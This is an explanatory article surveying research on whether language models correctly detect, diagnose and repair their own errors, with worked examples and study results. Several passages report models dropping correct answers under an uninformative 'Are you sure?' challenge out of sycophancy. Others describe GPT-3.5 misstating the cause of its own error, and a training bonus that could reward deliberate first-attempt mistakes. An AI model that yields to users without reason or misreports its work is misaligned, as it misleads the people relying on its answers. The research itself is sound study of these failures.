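# Whether language models correctly diagnose the causes of their own errors

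## What diagnosing an error involves

When a language model gives a wrong answer, a developer can show it the mistake, ask what went wrong, and have it write a rule to follow next time. Many systems now try to improve by collecting these written lessons instead of retraining the model. This method assumes that the model correctly identifies what caused the error. Research on "self-correction" has often failed to separate whether models can do this from whether they can fix their mistakes.

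A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, and producing an answer this way is called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how random the picks are, and at any temperature above zero the same question can get different answers on different runs. A chain of thought is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, and a reflection is text in which a model comments on its own earlier attempt. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflexion, a 2023 method that turns signals such as test results into written reflections and stores them. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) lists five more systems in which an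 agent (a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running code) keeps lessons from past runs and reads them later.

Developers want such lessons because nobody can write down every failure in advance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, acknowledges that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a system that, following written safety rules, decided not to cut a banana because a banana is fragile. A rule drawn from an observed failure at least covers something that happened. *IterAlign* (2024) used this approach in safety training by having a stronger model write principles based on failures found through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad replies).

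Written lessons may also make a repair last. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents that repaired a failed task and kept a written lesson retained 76.9% of their repairs when they attempted the same task again, compared with 52.4% for agents that only retried. This result doesn't show whether the lessons work as rules for new tasks.

### Five abilities and a wrong logarithm

*In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) describes a small error by a language model that illustrates most of the difficulty of diagnosis. The model was asked for the logarithm of 9 to base 1/3, that is, the power of 1/3 that equals 9. Since 1/3 = 3⁻¹, (1/3)ˣ equals 3⁻ˣ, which equals 9 = 3² only when x = −2. The model answered 2. In its chain of thought, it correctly restated the task as finding the exponent that gives 9, then rewrote 9 as 3² and reported the 2.

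Five different abilities bear on an error like this one:

- Detection is judging that the answer is wrong. Here a quick check would do it, because (1/3)² is 1/9.
- Location is identifying the step that went wrong, in this case the move from 3² to an exponent of 2.
- Diagnosis is stating why the error happened, for instance that the model overlooked the negative power in 1/3 = 3⁻¹.
- Repair is producing the correct answer, −2, in place of the wrong one.
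- Principle induction is writing, from one or more observed errors, a general instruction meant to prevent similar errors on new tasks.

Experiments show that a model can succeed at nearly any of these steps while failing an earlier one.

A model can correct an error without diagnosing it. Zhang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions to each of their example questions and kept the wrong ones, but another sample on the logarithm question might have included the minus sign. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much repeated sampling alone helps. On a set of grade-school word problems, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time, and the majority answer among nine samples was right 88.2% of the time, without any person or model reviewing the errors. Samanta and colleagues had models find their own faulty step and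 resume from just before it. This looks much more like real correction, but they leave open whether their gains come from anything beyond well-organised resampling.

Repair does not require detection either. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected models' wrong solutions to arithmetic word problems. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions to be wrong, yet corrected 43 of them when told to verify and fix its work. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of 168 and corrected 45. These are old models, and the detection figures should be treated with some caution because they cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. Still, GPT-3.5 detected its errors at about eight times Claude 3 Haiku's rate but corrected them at nearly the same rate.

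A model can flag an error in its answer but fail to identify a faulty step. The procedure of Samanta and colleagues had a separate exit for such runs. Among the runs that ended there, 51.3% of the initially correct answers were wrong by the end. In many of these cases the model had flagged an error that did not exist, so failing to find an error is itself some evidence that there is none. When the flaw is real, the model must still describe it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained the same models both to judge whether an answer had flaws and to describe them. They found no clear trend of the ability to describe flaws catching up with the ability to detect them as models grew, and inferred that large models have relevant knowledge that they do not articulate.

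A failed repair is weak evidence that the diagnosis was wrong, because models often fail to correct an error even when they are told where it is or given a good explanation of it. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini repaired 16.9% of wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when the most suspect passages were also marked. A good explanation helps more, but models still don't make full use of it. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave models up to ten further attempts, each after comments from a second model that had the correct answer and often the full solution. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stopped 15–25% short of the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback.

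*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that lessons from failure helped agents with the tasks they had failed but rarely with unseen ones.

### Three diagnoses, three rules

Someone who sees only the wrong logarithm could explain it in several ways, and each explanation leads to a different instruction.

| Possible diagnosis | Rule it would yield |
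|---|---|
| The model does not know what a logarithm is | Recall that the logarithm of x to base b is the power of b that equals x |
| The model computes powers carelessly | Work out powers of the base with care |
| The model lost the minus sign in 1/3 = 3⁻¹ | Write a base such as 1/3 as a negative power before comparing exponents |

The first diagnosis fits badly with the chain of thought, which opens with a usable definition of a logarithm. The second is hard to refute, mostly because it would fit almost any calculation error. Only the third identifies what separates 2 from −2.

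The model's rule combines the first two. It consists of an instruction to "accurately calculate the powers of the base in logarithm problems" and a restatement of the definition of a logarithm. All of this is true, but none of it mentions a sign, a reciprocal or a fractional base, and half of it repeats something the failed attempt had already got right.

The model had the information it needed when it wrote this rule. Zhang and colleagues gave it the wrong working, the correct working and the correct answer, and asked why the generated answer was wrong. They then asked for a general principle instead of a comment on "this one data point". That last request may be partly why the rule leaves out the minus sign, which looks like a detail of one data point. The printed example shows only the finished rule, so it is unclear whether the model missed the sign or identified it and then dropped it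 while generalising. These failures would need different remedies.

Zhang and colleagues follow the error with a test question, the logarithm of 125√5 to base √5. Without the rule the model answers 7/2; with it, the model gives the correct answer, 7. This question involves no minus sign, but in both errors the model reported the exponent for a simpler base: 9 is the second power of 3, not of 1/3, and 125√5 is 5 to the power 7/2. In general, the logarithm of bᵐ to base bᵏ is m/k, which gives 2/(−1) = −2 in the first case and (7/2)/(1/2) = 7 in the second. So "it solved for the wrong base" explains both mistakes, while "it lost the minus sign" describes only the first. A diagnosis can therefore be correct about one error but too specific to explain a related one. This single example cannot establish that the vague rule produced the 7, because the model might have given that answer in a fresh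 sample without the rule.

### Three senses of "cause"

Part of the trouble is that "why did this go wrong?" has at least three kinds of honest answer.

One is the step where the working or sequence of actions went wrong. For the logarithm, that is the line where 3² became an exponent of 2. The step is much harder to identify in long tasks, because the visible failure may come long after the decision that made it likely. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes agents whose reflections focus on the final symptom, such as having run out of moves, when choices made much earlier had caused the loss. A stricter definition counts a step as decisive only if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success.

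Another cause is the gap or habit in the model that produced the step. Someone writing a rule needs to know this cause, because the same step will never come up again in exactly the same form. It is also the hardest to see, because a gap is a tendency and a single sampled answer is poor evidence of one. To tell the three diagnoses apart, you would have to ask the model for other logarithms, some with whole-number bases and some with fractions, several times each, and see which ones it gets wrong.

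Li used the far easier method of asking models to classify their own errors. GPT-3.5 attributed 62% of its errors to calculation, while DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, attributed 77% of its errors to faulty logic or misreading the problem. From this, Li hypothesizes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist correction. The hypothesis may be right, but it rests on self-diagnoses that no human checked, as Li acknowledges. The evidence is also thin, because DeepSeek's separate shares of 44, 33 and 22% cannot come from its 30 errors and instead match 4, 3 and 2 out of 9.

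In the remaining sense, the cause is a circumstance outside the model. If a faulty scan had turned the base 1/3 into a 3, then 2 would have been the correct answer to the question the model received, and no rule about logarithms would explain the error. Such cases are common enough that researchers account for them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) distinguishes the claim that an answer contains an error from the claim that the question is underspecified, inconsistent or ambiguous. When Jiang and colleagues classified the errors that remained after repeated feedback, some involved ambiguous problems, or sound solutions in a format that the scoring did not accept.

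An agent's errors have more possible causes outside the model, because its behaviour also depends on stored notes and tool outputs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which tampered entries in a shared memory were mistaken for a fault in the model itself. Operators who make this mistake may retrain the model when they should isolate the memory.

Misattribution means naming something other than the real cause. It can happen within any of these senses or by confusing one with another. For example, "The model computed 2 instead of −2" is a fair description of the failure, but it doesn't explain the habit behind it.

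### With and without outside help

How much of the diagnosis a model must do itself depends on the information it receives. Huang and colleagues introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for when a model reviews and revises its answer with no new information about whether the answer was right. External feedback is information about the answer from outside the model, such as a failed test, a search result, a user's comment or another model's critique. An oracle label is a signal taken from the answer key, and its use in an experiment can be easy to miss. In some of the work that Huang and colleagues re-examined, the label was used only to stop the procedure once an answer was correct, but this kept the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes such set-ups as unrealistic, since a user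 who already had the answer would not need to ask.

Imperfect feedback, such as a user's comment, is available in practice and helps considerably. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions of flawed replies with and without the user's comment. In real conversations, a large model resolved 70% of the issues without the comment and 89% with it, while a small model resolved 26% without it and 53% with it.

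Feedback also differs in which of the five abilities it replaces. A model told only that its answer is wrong no longer has to detect the error, but it must still do the rest. A worked solution also spares it much of the work of locating the error, because it can compare the two texts line by line. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama-4-Maverick reached a final accuracy of 73.3% on AIME with detailed comments from another model, 26.7 percentage points higher than when it was told only that it was wrong. The model in the logarithm example had the most help, the full correct solution, so its rule is no evidence that it could have noticed the error unaided.

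## Noticing an error without being told

In ordinary use a model has only the question and its own answer, so it must notice that something is wrong before it can explain anything. A simple argument suggests that it should manage this:

1. Checking an answer is easier than producing one.
2. The model has the knowledge that checking requires, and uses it during a review.
3. When the review turns up an error, the model replaces the wrong answer with a better one.

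If producing an answer is harder than checking it, a second look should raise accuracy. This would also explain why a model able to correct its answer doesn't give the correct one at the first attempt, a puzzle that Huang and colleagues raised.

Each of the three premises holds for some tasks and fails for others. Even where all three hold, the conclusion can be false, because none of them covers answers that were right to begin with.

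### Where checking is easier

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the clearest case of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. The task is to find values for many true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. This may require searching an enormous number of combinations, but checking a proposed set of values takes one pass through the formula. Kamoi and colleagues give the similar example of combining four given integers to make 24, where simple arithmetic is enough to check a proposal. They also point to answers that split into parts. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each person's birthplace separately.

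Most questions have no quick way to check the answer. Checking the answer to a word problem often means solving it again, and the model does this with the same knowledge and tendencies that produced the error. A model that gets a date wrong will probably get it wrong again during the review. In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them only when verification is exceptionally easy.

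In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five recent models review their own answers on several benchmarks. On SAT, the review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy, for instance, rose from 78.6% to 92.7%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the SAT problems, but that figure reached 13.25% on hard multiple-choice questions. The researchers also had two stronger models rate the sub-tasks of a reasoning benchmark by how easily an answer could be checked and how much reasoning was required. The gain from review rose with both (rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.54), so ease of checking is probably not the whole explanation.

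### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on three benchmarks where earlier researchers had reported large gains from it: 1,219 grade-school word problems (GSM8K), 1,221 multiple-choice questions about common sense (CommonSenseQA) and 100 questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The model answered, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again using the feedback, for up to two rounds. The researchers ran the procedure once using the correct answers to decide when to stop, as in the earlier work, and once letting the model decide whether to keep its answer.

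| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

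The gains appear only with oracle labels, and guessing could produce some of them. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so two more guesses among the untried ones would fix half of a model's errors. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it actually reached.

The evidence that review does harm is less consistent. Llama-2's accuracy on the word problems fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two reviews. GPT-4-Turbo started at 91.5% and lost between half a point and 3.5 points, depending on the wording of the review prompt. Huang and colleagues tested it on only 200 questions per benchmark, so half a point is one question. For the strongest models of the time, the results are better evidence that review didn't help than that it hurt.

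The wording of the prompt probably also contributed to GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA. The standard instruction was to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues suggest that this pushed the model towards other options, many of which look relevant to the question.

They make too little of one of their examples of a successful correction, in which GPT-3.5 fixed its answer but misdiagnosed its mistake. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 people, and a bag costs $2, so she spends 16 × 0.75 × 2 = $24. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice and gives $18. In its review, the model claimed that its mistake was to say Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, but that figure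 comes from the question and is correct. It then calculated the right total. A rule based on this diagnosis would teach the model to distrust a number it had been given. The correction is also weak evidence that the model detected the error, because under the same instruction it claimed to find a mistake in a correct calculation about the price of yogurt.

Review also takes extra model calls, which a developer could use for something else. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses for each method, debate reached 83.0% on the word problems, about five points below the majority vote described earlier. They did not run an equivalent test of a single model reviewing itself, but voting would probably do better there too. Review left GPT-3.5 slightly less accurate than its first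 answers, while a vote among three samples raised the accuracy of an older version of the same model by 5.8 points.

### Gains from a weak first attempt

Even without an answer key, a study can overstate how well a model corrects itself if the prompt for the first attempt is weak. Kamoi and colleagues call such comparisons unfair. In some studies of harmful replies, for example, researchers asked for a harmless reply only during the review. In parts of Self-Refine, a well-known 2023 method, the prompt for the first answer contained examples with wrong labels, while the review prompts contained suitable examples.

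Huang and colleagues retested a Self-Refine task that asks for a text using 20 to 30 given words. The original study reported that self-correction raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%, but its first prompt had not clearly said that the text must include all of them, and the self-correction step supplied that missing instruction. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and the same self-correction procedure then lowered the share to 75.1%.

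Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks, after they set aside unfair comparisons and those that used oracle labels. Self-correction did work on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, with reliable external feedback such as the results of running code, and in models that developers had trained for it on large datasets. They see feedback as the bottleneck, because models can often improve an answer once someone shows them what is wrong with it.

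### A challenge that carries no information

If a model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, an uninformative challenge should do little to lower its accuracy. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered classification questions, and a simulated user then replied with one of five fixed phrases, such as "Are you sure?" The choice of phrase did not depend on the answer, so the reply gave no information about whether it was right.

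Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time. Accuracy fell for all ten models, by an average of 17 percentage points. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. Laban and colleagues attribute the losses to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with a user's apparent opinion. These are 2023 models, and the drops may be quite different in size today. The experiment still shows that a model can abandon right answers without finding any fault in them.

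All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, which is some sign that they detected their errors. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points.

### The arithmetic of revision

That combination looks odd, but it follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model answers a share A of questions correctly. A review then spoils a share h of the right answers and fixes a share r of the wrong ones. The right answers that survive make up A(1 − h) of all answers, and the repaired ones make up (1 − A)r, so

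new accuracy = A(1 − h) + (1 − A)r.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right (A = 0.80) and then reviews them all. If the review spoils 5% of the right answers (h = 0.05) and fixes 15% of the wrong ones (r = 0.15), it spoils 4 answers and fixes 3, so accuracy falls to 0.79. The model fixes wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, but it has four times as many right answers to spoil.

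The review improves accuracy only if the gains (1 − A)r exceed the losses Ah, so r/h must be greater than A/(1 − A). This threshold rises with accuracy, from 1 for a model that is right half the time to 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. In the FlipFlop experiment, GPT-4's first answers were right 88.4% of the time on average, which puts the threshold near 7.6. GPT-4 changed wrong answers only about three times as often as right ones, and some of those changes presumably led to another wrong answer.

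A model with low accuracy may not improve by reviewing its answers either. On the multiple-choice part of the reasoning benchmark that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5% after review. Their counts imply that the review corrected about 20% of the wrong answers but changed about 38% of the right ones to wrong.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) divides self-correction into essentially the same two rates, the chance of keeping a right answer (1 − h) and the chance of fixing a wrong one (r). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the calculation to repeated reviews by assuming that both rates stay constant. Accuracy A then settles where losses and gains balance, at Ah = (1 − A)r, or A = r/(r + h), which is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 in the worked example. A model that starts at 0.80 falls to 0.79, then to 0.782, and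 continues towards 0.75, while a model with the same rates that starts at 0.60 rises towards 0.75 and never passes it. Real rates are not always constant. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy in the first review and regained a little in the second.

In an experiment with GPT-3.5, the effect of self-criticism also depended on how good the initial answers were. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) had the model write four candidate answers to each question, criticise each one, and then compose a final answer from the candidates and criticisms. Compared with a control in which the model saw only the candidates, the criticisms raised a score for closeness to reference answers on TruthfulQA from 60.7 to 72.8, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.8% to 76.2%.

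To find out why, Li and colleagues varied the share of right answers among ten candidates for the HotpotQA questions. Reflection stopped helping once about 20% of the candidates were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. Because this threshold changes with difficulty, no single pair of rates describes a model on every question. The study is reprinted as a chapter of Yang's dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), but the chapter adds no evidence about newer models.

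This suggests asking for reflection when the initial answers are unreliable, but a user without the answer key can't tell when they are. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate the share of candidate answers that were right, but the results were unsatisfactory. They suggest looking at how much the candidates agree, although a model can be consistently wrong.

### People and models revising the same answers

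Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared five models with paid, non-expert annotators. Both groups answered each question, then saw it again with an earlier answer and decided whether to keep that answer. There were three tasks:

- Guess the rating, from 1 to 10, that accompanied each of 908 film reviews.
- Pick, from four options, the reasoning that best explains a given answer to a maths question (709 questions). The given answer may be wrong, so the task itself resembles diagnosing someone else's error.
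- Answer 250 questions about when events happened relative to one another.

The annotators improved on all three tasks. On the maths task, their average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the models' results changed by −1.4 to +0.5 points. On the film reviews, the annotators' squared error fell by 18%, while every model's error grew, by 5% to 29%.

A second attempt can differ from the first by chance, so Tao and colleagues also had the models answer again without seeing their earlier answers. They ran both conditions ten times. On the maths task, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 2.0 points worse when it saw its earlier answer. On the questions about events, Claude did 1.8 points better when it saw its earlier answer. That gain is statistically significant in the paper's results, although its text says that no model had a significant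 gain.

Models did not improve on the maths task, but they detected some of their errors, since they revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On the film reviews the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, perhaps because a rating of 7 that should have been 8 contains no mistake to find.

The revision formula explains much of why strong detection brought no gain, which Tao and colleagues treat as a puzzle. The models' initial accuracy on the maths task ranged from 75.0% for Mistral-Large to 94.8% for DeepSeek-R1, so to break even they needed to fix wrong answers at 3 to 18 times the rate at which they spoiled right ones. The ratio of 3 to 21, though, counts every revision, and while changing a right answer always spoils it, changing a wrong one can produce either of two other wrong options. If only a third of changes to wrong answers corrected them, a model would have to revise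 wrong answers 9 to 55 times as often as right ones to break even.

Tao and colleagues then removed the need for models to detect their own errors by telling them whether each answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option. This beat unaided review for all five models, but only by 1.1 to 7.4 points. A model that dropped its wrong answer and guessed among the remaining three options would fix 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%. Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed about 17%, far below the guessing rate. They may have repeated the answer they had just learned was wrong, or favoured a particular wrong alternative.

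For these weaker models, much of the benefit came from not changing right answers. Mistral-Large kept 97.8% of its right answers and fixed 17.1% of its wrong ones. The formula gives 0.750 × 0.978 + 0.250 × 0.171 = 0.776, which matches its measured accuracy. So the third premise can fail by itself, because a model may detect that its answer is wrong and still be unable to produce a better one.

Tao and colleagues conclude more generally that, without outside information, a model can't become less uncertain about the correct answer by rereading its own answer. This seems too strong. Models fix most of their errors when they review a proposed solution to a SAT problem, even though the solution adds no facts to those in the formula. A second pass can add computation without adding information. Tao and colleagues' reasoning would also imply that people can't improve their own work by rereading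 it.

The comparison with humans also calls for some caution. The instructions presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues instead told the model to change a film rating only if it identified a specific error, the harm shrank but did not disappear. Their agreement statistics for the second human pass also combine people who revised their own answers with people who revised someone else's. If the accuracy figures do the same, part of the annotators' advantage came from a second opinion.

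### Whether the 2023 result still holds

Newer tests still give little reason to expect much from reviewing an answer that is hard to check, but the claim that review lowers accuracy in all cases is out of date.

Stav and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score rose from 97% to 100% on SAT, and from 80.9% to 82.3% on the part of the reasoning benchmark without answer options. Its score on the multiple-choice part rose from 84.0% to 85.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. They suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning towards the first answer, which would leave fewer errors for a separate review to find. Tao and colleagues tested two GPT-5 series models on their maths task, and both did slightly worse after revising. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. None of these experiments tested the most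 capable models of late 2026.

The gains that Stav and colleagues report may also come partly from the extra attempt. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, rose from 13.5% to 20.0% on expert-level multiple-choice questions after a critique and a revision. Stav and colleagues did not compare this method with a vote among several samples, the test that debate had failed in 2023.

Scoring can also distort both apparent gains and apparent losses in accuracy. Researchers usually score answers with a program that extracts the final answer from the model's text and counts an answer it can't read as wrong. If the first response hits a length limit before stating an answer and the review states the correct one, accuracy rises even if the original reasoning was sound. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated changes involving an unreadable answer from revisions of readable answers. In the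 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, they accounted for more of the change in accuracy than the revisions did.

Chen and colleagues could reverse the apparent effect of review by changing the prompts. With prompts that often led to cut-off responses, review appeared to do harm. With repaired prompts, the same models appeared to gain on the same tasks, while the net change among readable answers stayed small. The researchers also forced readable answers out of reasoning that the models had already written. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect and the effect among readable answers, so format explains most of the gap but not all of it. In a small test on two large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, the apparent gains reached 27.5 points, but the net change among readable answers was zero in all five combinations.

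*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that review raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on grade-school word problems from 17.4% to 43.0%. The starting score is surprisingly low for that model, and unreadable answers might account for part of the gain. In the same study, review lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on yes-or-no reading questions from 80.8% to 72.3%.

A developer can use a gate to decide whether to accept each revision, based on signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. With a gate, Qwen2.5-7B reached 86.0% on the reading questions, better than either its first answers or its revisions alone.

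It is unclear how widely confidence-based self-correction works. Chen and colleagues repeated a published procedure on newer Qwen models and did not reproduce its reported gain. Among models of up to 12 billion parameters, they found only one combination of model and task where using confidence to decide which changes to accept looked even marginally useful. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed their answers on review, but their confidence was a poor guide to which changes to accept. Larger models had more informative confidence, but they changed so few answers that there was little to choose from.

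## Whether training to reason teaches self-checking

Most of the failures described so far come from models prompted to review a finished answer. Reasoning models might do better. Developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In this chain the model often writes "Wait", questions a step and tries another route without being prompted. If training has taught such models to catch their own errors, the results on prompted review may not apply to them.

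### How a reward can teach correction

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. For mathematics problems it works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several chains of thought for a problem, each ending in an answer.
2. A program compares each answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. An update makes the tokens in rewarded chains more probable and those in the other chains less probable.

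Suppose two chains of thought contain the same mistake. One carries it through to a wrong answer and gets a reward of 0. The other continues with "Wait", reworks the step, reaches the right answer and gets a reward of 1. The training update makes "Wait" and the reworking slightly more likely after similar mistakes. The model trains on its own mistakes, and nobody has to label them or demonstrate corrections.

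However, the reward depends only on the answer. A chain of reasoning that misidentifies the faulty step but still reaches the right answer receives the same reward as one that identifies it correctly. GPT-3.5's correction on the gift-bag problem would have received the full reward even though its account of the mistake was false. Accurate diagnosis probably leads to right answers more often, so training may favour it indirectly, but the procedure doesn't check for it.

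### Learning from finished corrections

Supervised fine-tuning, which requires less computation, trains a model to reproduce example texts, in this case errors and their corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this before developing their own method, SCoRe. Their model made two full attempts at each problem. Between attempts, they gave it the same instruction every time, which said there might be an error, whether or not there was one. They used the answer key in training but not in the final test.

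They collected two-attempt records from Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, and built two sets of examples from them. One contained only successful revisions of wrong answers. The other paired wrong solutions with right solutions to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
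|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired solutions and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns give shares of all problems. A model trained only on successful revisions had no examples of leaving a right answer alone, and it changed more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding such examples to the paired solutions stopped the model from spoiling right answers on its second attempt, but also stopped it from fixing wrong ones.

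Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is distribution shift, a mismatch between the errors in the examples and the errors the trained model makes. During training on the paired solutions, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. The other, which they call behaviour collapse, is that the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it with few or no edits. On the training problems, this is rewarded as much as real correction, so training does not favour correction.

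Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts removes the mismatch but not the collapse. In a standard version, both attempts improved while the gap between them did not. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift from those of the original model. The model can't succeed by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to improve on it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of

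α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns an extra α, and spoiling a right answer costs α.

With the bonus, two right answers earn a total reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, so the model earns more by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. There is little sign that the model exploited this, because its first attempts were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

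On mathematics, a second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points after SCoRe training, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. Of that 15.6-point change, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The share of right answers spoiled (h) fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the share of wrong answers fixed (r) rose from 9.7% to 14.5%. The model therefore mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. In programming, most of the gain came from fixing more wrong answers. Training Gemini 1.0 Pro with SCoRe raised the share of problems fixed from 7.9% to 15.2% and lowered the share spoiled from 4.9% to 3.0%.

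SCoRe's revisions also raised accuracy more than the same number of extra independent solutions did, a comparison that many studies of prompted review leave out. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When half of the 32 were revisions, the vote raised it by 10.5 points.

### Planted errors

If fixed examples fail because they contain the wrong errors, examples that cover errors better might help. The idea in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) comes from self-driving cars, where engineers artificially shift the camera view during training and teach the system to steer back into the lane.

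The researchers trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They started with correct worked solutions and planted one to four errors in a fifth of them. Before each chosen step, they inserted a wrong version of it and the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake". For example, before 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252, they might insert the same sum with a false carry, giving 106,252. They trained the models to produce the admission of a mistake and the correction but not the wrong step, so that the models would not learn to make the errors.

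The planted errors closely resembled real ones. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues trained each model only on correct solutions, then collected 100 faulty solutions from it. They generated 10,000 planted errors for the point where each solution first went wrong. At least one planted error exactly matched the real one in 95% to 99% of cases.

To test correction, they cut solutions off right after the first error and had the models continue. They compared planted errors with natural ones, which came from versions of the models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 flagged 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. The best result on natural errors was Qwen2.5's on multiplication, where it flagged 78%. It corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones.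 The training raised overall accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for two models and nothing for Gemma 3.

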